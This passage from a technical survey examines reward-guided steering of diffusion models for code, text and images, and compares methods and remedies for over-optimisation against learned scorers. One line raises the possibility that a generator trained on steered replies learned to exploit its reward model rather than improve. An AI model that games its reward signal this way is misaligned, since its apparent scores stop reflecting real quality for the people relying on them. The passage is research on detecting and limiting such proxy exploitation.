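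Averaged over all nine combinations, going from one update to four raised the reward, which is the predicted quality, considerably, from 5.97 to 6.51, but barely changed the judge's rating, which rose from 4.11 to 4.13. Harder steering did no clear damage within this range. The judge does seem able to detect worse replies. When Tejaswi and colleagues halved the number of denoising steps, so that the generator committed two tokens at a time, the ratings of steered replies fell by about 0.3 on every collection.

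A better scorer helped more than extra updates did. At three updates per step, replacing the smallest reward model with the largest raised the judge's average rating from 4.04 to 4.12. Gao and colleagues found that larger proxies withstand more optimisation. The results of this sweep may follow the same pattern, but the differences are too small to confirm it. From one update to five, the average rating fell by 0.02 with the smallest model, barely changed with the middle one and rose by 0.01 with the largest.

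Tejaswi and colleagues also trained the generator on steered replies so that it would learn to write high-scoring text without steering. After 500 training steps, its reward was up to 0.90 higher than with a standard reinforcement learning method. They measured this gain only with the reward model used for steering, so it's unclear whether the replies improved or the generator learned to exploit the reward model.

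### How accurate GradGuide's scorer is

Shao and colleagues report no comparable sweep for GradGuide. Their evidence comes from measuring the scorer's accuracy and from replacing it with the same network before training:

| | HumanEval-X, untrained | HumanEval-X, trained | MBPP, untrained | MBPP, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with test results | 0.056 | 0.848 | 0.117 | 0.837 |
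| Calibration error | 0.377 | 0.024 | 0.163 | 0.030 |
| Average error | 0.533 | 0.074 | 0.472 | 0.111 |
| Effect of steering on pass@1 (points) | −8.5 | +31.1 | −5.3 | +31.5 |

Calibration error is the average gap between the average predicted score and the share of programs that pass, measured within groups of programs with similar scores. An error of 0.024 means an average gap of 2.4 percentage points.

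The last row shows how much steering depends on the scorer. With the untrained network, Dream-Coder solved about 14 fewer problems on HumanEval-X and 21 fewer on MBPP than it did without steering. Random edits left the HumanEval-X pass rate unchanged, so the damage probably came from following a misleading score rather than from disturbing the program. The untrained network's rank correlation was 0.581 on held-out CodeContests problems, but this moderate accuracy didn't carry over to the two benchmarks. The trained scorer's correlation fell much less, from 0.921 on CodeContests to about 0.84 on the benchmarks.

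A scorer can also achieve a high rank correlation across a whole benchmark partly by recognising which problems are easy, whereas steering requires it to compare programs for the same problem. Shao and colleagues tested this on CodeContests, using pairs of programs for the same problem that had different results. The trained scorer ordered 93.3% of the pairs correctly, compared with 72.3% for the untrained one. They don't give this figure for HumanEval-X or MBPP.

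Some of the scorer's errors are also much larger than the average. On MBPP, the trained scorer had an average error of 0.111 and a mean squared error of 0.051. The mean squared error can't exceed the average error multiplied by the largest error, so at least one prediction was wrong by about 0.46 or more. Strong steering could push the token distribution towards such an error if it is an overestimate.

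At the strength Shao and colleagues used, GradGuide broke few working programs. On HumanEval-X, it fixed 49 programs and broke 3, roughly 5% of those that passed without steering. On MBPP, it fixed 124 and broke 4, roughly 4%. By comparison, asking DeepSeek-Coder to rewrite its failed programs fixed 19 and broke 17 on HumanEval-X, and fixed 7 and broke 6 on MBPP.

These counts don't rule out over-optimisation. GradGuide skips proposal correction when the scorer already rates the decoded program highly, so many working programs were probably never at much risk. The counts also leave out partial successes, so a program that went from passing 80% of its tests to passing 20% after steering would count as a failure both times. About 53 programs on HumanEval-X and 159 on MBPP failed before and after steering, and Shao and colleagues don't report whether they got closer to passing.

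A more basic limit is that Shao and colleagues measured the scorer's accuracy on finished programs the generators wrote without steering. The training examples came from the same three generators, run with 32 to 256 denoising steps and at temperatures from 0 to 1. For problems that none of these programs solved, the researchers added correct solutions from GPT-5. The runs with few steps or high temperatures probably exposed the scorer to some incoherent code, but it never trained on blended tokens or steered programs. The accuracy figures therefore apply to unsteered programs, and the scorer could be much less accurate on the programs that steering produces.

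Shao and colleagues define a threshold for proposal correction and a budget for remasking, but only report results with each part of GradGuide switched on or off. Those results are the closest thing to a strength sweep. On MBPP, the pass rate was 27.7% without steering, 35.5% with proposal correction alone, 47.9% with remasking alone and 59.2% with both. There is no sign here that more steering lowers the pass rate, but the two parts do different things, so running both isn't the same as making either one stronger.

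GradGuide may also steer fairly gently. It averages at most 76 passes through the scorer per program, while EntRGi makes at least 128 gradient updates per reply. The comparison is rough because the size of each update also matters.

### What happened with images

An image diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it over many steps. Developers steer it with networks that predict how attractive an image is or how much people will like it for a given prompt. Images need no argmax step, so a tiny change that raises the predicted score can survive into the final picture. This makes over-optimisation easier to produce in images than in programs, and researchers have studied it more there.

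Researchers disagree about which methods are most prone to over-optimisation. Kim, Kim and Park (2025), in *Test-time Alignment of Diffusion Models without Reward Over-optimization*, associate it with fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights. They argue that approximate guidance during generation tends not to raise the target score enough. Their presentation slides list low diversity as a symptom of over-optimisation. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization*, also report that reinforcement learning and direct backpropagation often lead to over-optimisation and to outputs that are too alike. But Tang (2025), in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization*, found a similar problem with DNO, which adjusts the noise during generation and leaves the weights unchanged. The basic version of DNO sometimes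 produced high-scoring images that the original model would not have generated.

Kim, Gouk and Hospedales (2025), in *Test-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Null-Text Embedding Optimisation*, compared three ways of steering the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 toward a high PickScore, a prediction of human preference. They then rated the images with other scorers:

| Method | PickScore (target) | Aesthetic score | ImageReward |
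|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.218 | 5.232 | 0.339 |
| DNO | 0.289 | 5.075 | 0.396 |
| DAS | 0.258 | 5.382 | 0.871 |
| Null-TTA | 0.315 | 5.431 | 0.946 |

DAS, from Kim, Kim and Park, generates several candidates together and favours those with high rewards. Null-TTA, from Kim, Gouk and Hospedales, uses gradients to adjust the empty-prompt embedding that the generator uses as a reference point.

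DNO raised the target score by a third while the aesthetic score fell. Null-TTA raised the target further and improved the other scores too, so a large gain in the target doesn't have to reduce quality. The difference may be that DNO changes the noise, which can vary in many ways that mean nothing to a viewer, while Null-TTA changes a text embedding, which tends to alter the content or style of the picture. Token probabilities are probably more like the text embedding, but steering them can still make meaningless changes to a program, such as a new variable name that happens to raise the score.

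Scorers not used for steering are also imperfect. In a blind comparison with 16 people, Null-TTA ranked first 42.2% of the time, DNO 30.9% and DAS 26.9%. The participants slightly preferred DNO to DAS, although DAS scored higher on both the aesthetic score and ImageReward.

One of their smaller experiments comes closest to the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured for chatbots. Kim, Gouk and Hospedales varied a setting that makes optimisation intensify sooner and the penalty for leaving the original model fade sooner. The target this time was HPSv2, another predictor of human preference:

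| Setting | HPSv2 (target) | PickScore | Aesthetic score | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.318 | 0.225 | 5.404 | 0.664 |
| 0.008 | 0.346 | 0.228 | 5.449 | 0.741 |
| 0.016 | 0.399 | 0.226 | 5.266 | 0.700 |

The target score rose throughout, while the other three rose and then fell. Those three remained above their unsteered values even at the strongest setting. This evidence is only suggestive, because there were just three settings and the differences were small.

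A badly chosen target can do far more damage. When Kim, Gouk and Hospedales rewarded small file sizes, DNO reduced the average image from 81 to 30 kilobytes, but ImageReward fell from 0.338 to −1.541 and the aesthetic score from 5.236 to 3.988. The target had little to do with whether an image was good. Scorer error wasn't the cause, because a computer can measure file size exactly.

More recent results are milder. Jeon and Kim (2026), in *RadAG*, steered a newer generator, FLUX.2-klein, on 5,000 image captions. On the 4-billion-parameter version, a gradient method called FreeDoM raised the aesthetic score from 5.292 to 6.149, while ImageReward fell from 1.071 to 1.026 and two other measures of visual quality improved. Their own method, RadAG, raised the aesthetic score to 6.521 and ImageReward to 1.107. With PickScore as the target on this version, all the gradient methods they tested improved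 all three other scores.

The number of gradient steps may explain part of the contrast. FLUX.2-klein generates an image in four steps, and RadAG computes one reward gradient at each. Null-TTA makes at least five updates at each of 100 steps, or at least 500 in total. Jeon and Kim also chose RadAG's settings on a separate set of captions, which probably ruled out steering strengths that visibly spoil the images. PickScore and HPSv2 both build on a network called CLIP, so they may also share weaknesses, and an image that exploits one could score too high on the other.

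The image results show that following a gradient can produce high scores that don't reflect quality. We can't predict from these results how often this happens with code, where argmax removes many of the small changes.

### An experiment that could tell the gaps apart

EntRGi's sweep doesn't include soft scores, and GradGuide's results include neither soft scores nor a sweep. An experiment that varied steering strength and recorded the soft score, the decoded score and the execution result at every denoising step would show whether stronger steering widens the gap between the first two, the last two, or both.

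The simplest way to vary the steering strength in GradGuide would be to change the number of gradient steps per correction, for example 0, 1, 3, 10 and 30, while keeping the penalties and the edit budget fixed. A second series should raise the threshold τ, because further steps have little effect once the soft score reaches it. Researchers should record the three numbers before and after each correction to separate its effect from the generator's own progress. They should also keep the test results out of the steering, because GradGuide could otherwise retry based on them.

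With increasing strength, the averages could follow several patterns:

| Soft score | Decoded score | Execution result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Rises | Stronger steering still helps |
| Rises | Unchanged | Unchanged | The relaxation gap is growing |
| Rises | Rises | Falls | Steering is over-optimising the scorer |
| Falls | Falls | Falls | The gradient steps are too large |

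Drafts should be compared at the same stage of generation. Early drafts rarely compile at any steering strength, and the relaxation gap vanishes by the last step, so intermediate drafts provide most of the useful information about the gap. Running the finished program would still be necessary to determine whether a gap had done any harm.

The experiment would need enough problems to detect a modest decline. With a pass rate of about 65%, the standard error on HumanEval-X's 164 problems is 3.7 percentage points. Adding MBPP's 397 problems reduces it to about 2.1 points, and comparing the same problems at every steering strength would reduce the error further. Repeating each run with several random seeds at a temperature above zero would show how much of a change is due to chance.

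The amount of computation looks manageable. Running five steering strengths with five seeds each on HumanEval-X would produce about 1.05 million drafts over 256 steps. If compiling and testing took one second per draft, this would take about 290 hours of processor time, which could be split across many processors. Consecutive drafts often decode to the same program, so fewer test runs would be needed. At 50 milliseconds per pass, scoring every decoded draft would take less than 15 hours on one graphics processor.

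A much smaller check could run the scorer on programs that GradGuide has already produced and compare its average prediction with the average share of tests they pass. On unsteered programs the two should nearly agree, because the scorer is well calibrated there. If the scorer predicted an average of 0.90 for steered programs that passed only 70% of their tests, steering would have created an average proxy gap of 0.20. For HumanEval-X, this check would take 164 passes through the scorer, or about eight seconds.

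## Keeping the predicted score and the real program in agreement

Most remedies reduce either the relaxation gap or the proxy gap, but not both. Suppose a soft program scores 0.90, its decoded version scores 0.50, and the decoded program passes 40% of its tests. The relaxation gap, between the two scores, is 0.40, and the proxy gap, between the decoded score and the pass rate, is 0.10. A more accurate scorer would therefore remove only a small part of the error. If the decoded program scored 0.80 and still passed 40% of its tests, most of the error would come from the scorer, and more careful decoding would help little.

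### Scoring the result of each correction

GradGuide scores the generator's decoded proposal before correcting it, but doesn't score the corrected version until a later step. A check could decode the corrected distributions, score the resulting program, and discard the correction if that program scores lower than the proposal. No single correction could then lower the decoded score. The check needs one forward pass through the scorer, which takes less than the 50 milliseconds that a forward and backward pass take together.

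Discarding a bad correction still leaves the program uncorrected. Constrained Discrete Diffusion, which Cardei and colleagues used for molecules and toxic text, instead keeps correcting until the decoded output passes. When they started the corrections later in generation or ran them at only some of the steps, all 200 test samples still came in under the toxicity limit, at least as measured by the scorer that steered them. Checking every step may therefore be unnecessary.

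Repeated correction has no general guarantee of success. *Neuro-Symbolic Generative Diffusion Models for Physically Grounded, Robust, and Safe Generation* (Christopher, Cardei and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar procedure and guarantees convergence only for convex constraints. A constraint is convex if every point on the line between two allowed points is also allowed. The requirement that variable names match is not convex. Suppose one soft program gives `x` a probability of 0.9 in the declaration and 0.6 in the return statement, and another gives it 0.4 and 0.1, with the remaining probability on `y`. The first decodes to `x`, `x` and the second to `y`, `y`, so the names match in both. Halfway between them, the probabilities of `x` are 0.65 and 0.35, which decode to `x`, `y` and break the constraint.

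### Sharper distributions and slower commitment

Another option is to sharpen each distribution before scoring it, by raising the probabilities to the power 1/T and rescaling them to sum to one. In the earlier variable-name example, with `x` at 0.55 in the declaration and `y` at 0.55 in the return statement, the soft score was 0.90 although the decoded function didn't compile. At T = 0.1, each 0.55 becomes 0.88 and the soft score drops to 0.24, far below the threshold of 0.8, so correction continues.

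Correction can still leave the wrong program in place. The gradient moves both positions toward an even split, and once the original probabilities reach 0.51 and 0.49, the sharpened score is back at 0.8. Argmax still picks `x` and then `y`. A lower temperature narrows the range of probabilities where this happens but also weakens the gradient. At T = 0.02, the gradient at the starting point is less than a hundredth of its unsharpened size, so correction would barely change the probabilities.

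Committing fewer tokens at once lets the generator take each chosen token into account when it predicts the next ones. GradGuide commits about two tokens per step, so committing one would double the number of generator passes. For Dream-Coder, that would raise the unsteered time from about 4.2 to 8.5 seconds per program. Kawamura and colleagues found that the pace matters, but they used no scorer, so we can't tell how much a slower pace would help under steering. A slower pace also wouldn't fix a single token that is wrong from the start.

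### Computing the probability of a valid string

The expected score is the average score over all the programs that a soft program could produce. Calculating it takes far too much computation for most scorers, but there is a fast, exact method for some simple constraints. Kim, Berg-Kirkpatrick and D'Antoni (2026) use this method in *Continuous Diffusion Models Can Obey Formal Syntax* to steer text toward matching a regular expression, a pattern that defines a set of allowed strings. For example, the pattern might require a date written as four digits, a hyphen and two digits.

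Software can check a regular expression with a finite automaton, a machine that reads one token at a time and keeps track of which of a fixed number of states it is in. Given token distributions instead of tokens, the same machine yields a probability for each state. For the two variable names, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Before reading anything, the machine is in its start state with probability 1.
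2. After the declaration, it is in the state "declared `x`" with probability 0.55 and "declared `y`" with probability 0.45.
3. After the return statement, it is in the state "names match" with probability 0.55 × 0.45 + 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.495.

This equals the expected score from the earlier section. In general, the update at position k is

p_k = p_(k−1) · M_k,

where p_k lists the probabilities of the states and M_k(q, r) is the total probability of the tokens at position k that take the machine from state q to state r. After the last position, the probabilities of the accepting states add up to the probability of a valid string. The work grows with the length of the text and the number of transitions between states, whereas listing every possible string would take exponentially many steps.

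Kim and colleagues' tool, Diffinity, steers a model called PLAID by following the gradient of the logarithm of this probability. PLAID has 1.3 billion parameters and gradually removes noise from token embeddings instead of filling in masks. A decoder turns the noisy embeddings into one token distribution per position, so the calculation above applies at every step.

Part of the relaxation gap remains because PLAID takes the argmax at the end, while the calculation assumes random sampling. The difference shrinks as the distributions become more certain. If each of 64 top tokens has a probability of 0.99, the argmax string has a probability of about 0.53. If that string were invalid, all the valid strings together would have a probability of at most 0.47, so a computed probability of validity above 0.47 proves that the output is valid.

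Kim and colleagues tested 70 patterns for JSON, a structured data format, and 110 for ordinary language, such as requiring a given word near the end. They compared Diffinity with two methods that block invalid tokens directly and with a learned classifier, which predicted whether the output would match the pattern:

| Method | JSON patterns satisfied | Language patterns satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, blocking invalid tokens | 77.0% | 20.5% |
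| LLaDA 8B, blocking invalid tokens | 63.3% | Nearly 100% |
| PLAID, best learned classifier | 0% | 2.3% |
| PLAID, Diffinity | 68.4% | 92.9% |

GPT-2 often reached its length limit before completing the pattern. LLaDA satisfied the language patterns, but its perplexity rose from 23.9 to 222.8. Diffinity's perplexity was 60.0, compared with 61.6 for PLAID without steering, but its fluency rating from a language-model judge fell from 46.0 to 35.8 out of 100.

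The classifier result is the closest parallel to steering with a program scorer. The best classifier ranked a random valid example above a random invalid one 81% of the time. Steering raised its average score from 0.4 to 0.6, yet almost none of the outputs matched their patterns. Kim and colleagues don't report the classifier's scores on the decoded text, so the failure could come from either gap. They also ran the classifier at the steering strength that worked best for Diffinity, which may not have suited the classifier.

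With the exact probability, raising the steering strength from 1.0 to 2.5 increased the share of JSON patterns satisfied from 30.4% to 68.4%, though almost a third of the JSON outputs were still invalid. Stronger steering would be expected to help here, because a correctly calculated score has no errors for the steering to exploit.

The method doesn't extend to program correctness because a finite automaton has a fixed number of states. It can track how much of a date it has read, but checking a program's behaviour can require tracking the value of every variable. An automaton that accepts exactly the correct programs of at most 512 tokens exists, since there are finitely many of them, but building it would require knowing which programs are correct, which is the original problem.

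The size of the automaton limits the approach even for simple patterns. A wildcard adds a transition for every token in the vocabulary, and the smallest automaton in the tests had 71,735 transitions. Generating one sample with it took 73.6 seconds, compared with 33.3 without steering. Automata with more than three million transitions could need more memory than the model. Kim and colleagues suggest the approach could cover programming-language grammars if the length is capped, but a grammar describes which programs are well formed, not what they do.

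### Counting the tokens already chosen

Tomasi, Moor and colleagues (2026), in *Primal-Dual Guided Decoding for Constrained Discrete Diffusion*, avoid soft scores altogether. Their method applies when each token makes a fixed contribution to a total, such as 1 for a word about the ocean and 0 for any other word. The total over L positions has to reach a target R. At each step, the method replaces the generator's probability x(v) for token v with

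y(v) = x(v) · exp(λ · b(v)) / Σ x(u) · exp(λ · b(u)),

where b(v) is the token's contribution and the sum runs over all tokens u. For a fixed λ, this is the exact solution to a trade-off between a higher total and a smaller KL divergence, so the method needs no gradient steps. After the sampler has committed m tokens with a total contribution of C, it sets

λ = λ₀ · exp(−η · (C − R · m/L)),

where λ₀ is the starting value and η controls how strongly λ reacts.

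If the target is ten ocean words in 256 tokens, with λ₀ = 0.1 and η = 2, a text on schedule would contain 2.5 ocean words after 64 tokens. If it contains only one, λ rises to about 2.0, which raises the probability of an ocean word from 1% to 7%. If it already contains four, λ falls to 0.005 and the probability stays at about 1%. C counts only committed tokens, so a blend of tokens can't inflate the count.

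Tomasi and colleagues compared five methods on three tasks. The text task was to write children's stories with at least ten ocean words, and the molecule task required a minimum molecular weight. For the playlist task, they reported the share of generated tracks that belonged to a requested subgenre.

| Method | Stories that passed | Molecules that passed | Tracks in subgenre | Sampling cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
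| No steering | 0.5% | 29.4% | 1.1% | 1.00× |
| Fixed bias toward useful tokens | 81.9% | 41.4% | 1.7% | 1.03× |
| Learned classifier | 0.0% | 42.8% | 1.9% | 1.09× |
| Constrained Discrete Diffusion | 38.0% | 42.2% | 9.2% | 7.28× |
| Primal-dual guidance | 92.1% | 48.5% | 9.3% | 1.03× |

The fixed bias overshot, averaging 19.2 ocean words per story, while primal-dual guidance averaged 11.0. But the result depends heavily on η, and only 20.5% of the stories passed when η was 0.1. A more aggressive rule for updating λ raised the pass rate to 100%, but the stories contained more than twice as many ocean words as required.

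An output can meet the target and still be poor. On the larger LLaDA 8B, every output passed, but some repeated the word "ocean" over and over. The share of chemically valid molecules fell from 59.9% to 49.9%.

The playlists also show a proxy gap, because each token stands for a cluster of similar-sounding tracks and only some of them belong to the requested subgenre. In a separate test with k-pop, the learned classifier raised the share of suitable clusters from 51.0% to 94.0%, but the share of actual k-pop tracks rose only from 5.2% to 6.1%. Primal-dual guidance reached 79.6% for clusters and 36.7% for tracks. An exact count of clusters removed the relaxation gap, but it was still a poor predictor of how many tracks belonged to the requested genre.

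For code, the method could enforce a minimum number of comments or discourage certain function calls. It can't enforce correctness, because a token's effect on correctness depends on the rest of the program. For example, replacing `<` with `<=` can fix one loop and break another.

### Why one method reached both 38% and zero violations

In the comparison by Tomasi and colleagues, Constrained Discrete Diffusion met its constraint in only 38.0% of the stories, yet Cardei and colleagues report no violations in any of their own experiments. The most likely reason is that Cardei and colleagues allowed the method more computation. In their toxicity experiment, it could run up to 1,000 rounds of ten gradient steps for each correction, and it stopped early only when the decoded text passed. Tomasi and colleagues ran five rounds of ten steps when steering molecules. They don't give the number for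 stories, but the method used 7.28 times as much computation overall as normal sampling, which suggests a low limit there too. By comparison, average generation time in the toxicity experiment was 14 to 87 times that of the unsteered model.

A method that stops only when the output passes will have a violation rate near zero, given enough time. With a cap of five rounds, it has to continue with its current output even if that output fails. The stopping rule therefore partly explains the zero, and the cap partly explains the 38.0%.

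The tasks also differ in difficulty. Without steering, about 68% of the continuations of toxic prompts already met the strictest toxicity limit, while only 0.5% of the stories contained ten ocean words. Lowering toxicity may mean changing a few words, but adding ten ocean words requires changes throughout the story.

The two papers also count molecules differently. Cardei and colleagues calculated violations among valid molecules only, whereas Tomasi and colleagues counted an invalid molecule as a failure. In the second comparison, 59.7% of the molecules from Constrained Discrete Diffusion were valid, so the 42.2% that passed make up about 71% of the valid ones. Counting only valid molecules therefore narrows the difference but doesn't remove it. Neither group ran the method with both budgets on the same task, so the effect of the budget is still an inference.

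### Running exact checks during generation

The remedies so far don't correct a scorer that wrongly passes a real program, but a compiler or a set of tests can. GradGuide's design allows either one to trigger the reopening of part of a program. The check has to run on decoded drafts, because a compiler can't process masks or blended tokens. If one check takes a second, ten checks per program would more than double GradGuide's average time of eight seconds. Developers would also need tests separate from those used for grading, and a wrong program can still pass weak tests.

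An exact check also doesn't identify what GradGuide should change. When the scorer has wrongly passed the program, the scorer's gradient is zero, so remasking can use only the generator's uncertainty. A compiler error is more helpful because it usually includes a line number.

The security half of Constrained Diffusion for Code, called Mid-Diffusion Feedback Injection (MDFI), uses a checker that does report locations. Shao and colleagues built it around a static analyser, which looks for dangerous patterns in code without running it. MDFI works in four steps:

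1. At a few points during generation, it decodes a draft and replaces each remaining mask with a placeholder name, so that the analyser can parse the incomplete program.
2. The analyser traces how data moves through the draft. It reports a flaw if, for example, text from a user could reach a system command without being made safe first.
3. If the flaw lies in existing code, MDFI masks that code again. If something is missing, such as a length check, it inserts new masks where the check should go.
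4. It adds a short hint about the repair to the prompt, and the generator fills in the masks during the remaining steps.

Shao and colleagues tested MDFI with Dream-Coder on two benchmarks, CWEval and LLMSecEval+, which run separate tests for function and security. Converted to numbers of programs, the results were:

| Programs that pass | CWEval (108) | LLMSecEval+ (150) |
|---|---|---|
| Security tests | 20 → 45 | 82 → 121 |
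| Both function and security tests | 13 → 37 | 22 → 37 |

MDFI raised the joint success rate on CWEval from 12.0% to 34.3%, while asking the generator for secure code raised it only to 13.9%. MDFI broke none of the programs that already passed both kinds of test, and it added 2.3% to the average generation time. Half of the 24 additional successes were in Python, and only one was in C. Shao and colleagues compared different sizes for the reopened region on CWEval itself, and joint success ranged from 24.1% to the reported 34.3%, so the settings may suit this benchmark unusually well.

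The analyser has to handle unfinished code. On LLMSecEval+, Shao and colleagues replaced their own analyser with standard tools. Bandit and Semgrep each raised joint success by 2.6 percentage points, compared with 10.0 for the original analyser, and Semgrep almost quadrupled the generation time. CodeQL timed out.

A static analyser is still a proxy for security, because it can miss flaws outside its rules and report flaws that don't exist. But MDFI never follows a gradient toward code that the analyser overrates, as a method guided by a neural scorer can, so it is less likely to produce code with flaws the analyser misses. The generator can still produce such code by chance.

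### Valid code that does the wrong thing

A method can reliably satisfy one requirement but do little to satisfy the others. After MDFI, 121 of the 150 programs on LLMSecEval+ passed the security tests, but 84 of those failed the function tests.

The grammar-constrained decoder from the earlier comparison with GradGuide shows this more clearly. It blocks tokens that would leave no grammatical way to complete the program. On HumanEval-X, it raised the share of Dream 7B's programs that compiled from 40.2% to 70.7%, but the share that passed their tests rose only from 10.4% to 11.0%. Among programs that compiled, the share that passed fell from 26% to 16%.

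The extra valid programs helped Dream 7B when it could make ten attempts, raising the share of problems solved from 51.8% to 60.4%. DiffuCoder and Dream-Coder solved fewer problems in ten attempts with the grammar constraint than without it. A program that follows the grammar may still fail to compile, because a grammar typically doesn't check whether a variable exists or has the right type. On MBPP, the constraint slightly reduced the number of programs that compiled for all three generators.

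### Improving the scorer and stopping sooner

When exact checks are too slow or unavailable, developers can try to make the scorer harder to exploit, for example by using an **ensemble**. Several separately trained scorers rate each program, and steering uses the lowest rating. If three scorers give a program 0.95, 0.93 and 0.30, steering uses 0.30 rather than the average of 0.73. If each scorer wrongly accepts 5% of faulty programs and their mistakes are independent, all three accept about 1 in 8,000 faulty programs. That rises to 1 in 20 if they all make the same mistakes.

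An ensemble of three scorers based on GradGuide's would need about 1.9 times the computation of one scorer, instead of three times. The adapters affect only the last 12 of the network's 28 layers, so the scorers could share the first 16. But sharing those layers, the training programs and the imperfect labels would also make the scorers more likely to make the same mistakes.

The image experiments are indirect evidence that a second scorer can help. DNO raised PickScore by a third but lowered the aesthetic score, so a rule that required both to rise would have rejected the change on average. Shao and colleagues report results with only one scorer at a time, so the results don't show how reliable an ensemble remains when steering optimises against all of its members.

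**Retraining on steered programs** addresses scorer mistakes that steering has already exposed. Developers would run GradGuide on training problems, test the resulting programs, and add the programs and their test results to the scorer's training data. The original training took about 1.8 hours on one graphics processor, but generating 10,000 steered programs at eight seconds each would take about 22 hours, plus the time to run them.

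The best available measurement is of the first round of training, on unsteered programs. That round turned an 8.5-point loss from steering into a 31.1-point gain on HumanEval-X. Later rounds would probably bring less, as Gao and colleagues' formula suggests, and new steering can always lead to scorer errors that the latest data don't cover. Retraining on finished programs also doesn't constrain the scorer's output on blended tokens. Developers could label a blend by sampling several programs from it and averaging their test results, but each label would then require running several programs.

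**Early stopping** limits how far steering can exploit the scorer's errors, but doesn't correct them. Developers try several steering strengths on problems set aside for this purpose, run the finished programs, and keep the strength with the highest pass rate. They can't use the predicted score to make this choice. The best point can come early. In many of Rafailov and colleagues' least restricted runs, it came after a quarter of the training data. A fixed limit on KL or chi-squared divergence has a similar purpose, but developers still need test results to choose the limit.

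The set of problems must be large enough to reveal a modest decline. If a stronger setting repairs 2% of programs and breaks 5%, it takes about 300 problems for the three-point loss to be twice its standard error. Early stopping also chooses one strength for all programs, so some will get too much steering and others too little. Shao and colleagues used held-out problems to choose which version of the scorer to keep, and the one from the third of up to five passes through the training data did best. This guards against overtraining the scorer but doesn't show how strongly it can steer before programs get worse.

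### Costs and remaining failures

| Remedy | Gap addressed | Cost | Remaining failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score the program after each correction | Relaxation | One scorer pass per correction | There may be no better correction nearby |
| Sharpen distributions before scoring | Relaxation | Weaker gradients at low temperatures | Near-ties can still pass |
| Commit one token per step instead of two | Relaxation | Twice as many generator passes | A single token can be wrong |
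| Compute the probability of a valid string | Relaxation | About 2–3 times the generation time | Covers only regular patterns |
| Count committed tokens | Relaxation | About 3% more time | Covers only totals of fixed token values |
| Compile and test drafts | Proxy | One run per draft checked | Weak tests accept wrong programs |
| Run a static analyser | Proxy, for security | 2–6% more time | Misses some flaws and most wrong behaviour |
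| Use three scorers | Proxy | About 1.9 times the scorer computation | Scorers can share mistakes |
| Retrain on steered programs | Proxy | About a day of computing per 10,000 programs | Steering can find new errors |
| Stop at the best tested strength | Proxy | Test runs on hundreds of problems | Existing scorer errors remain |
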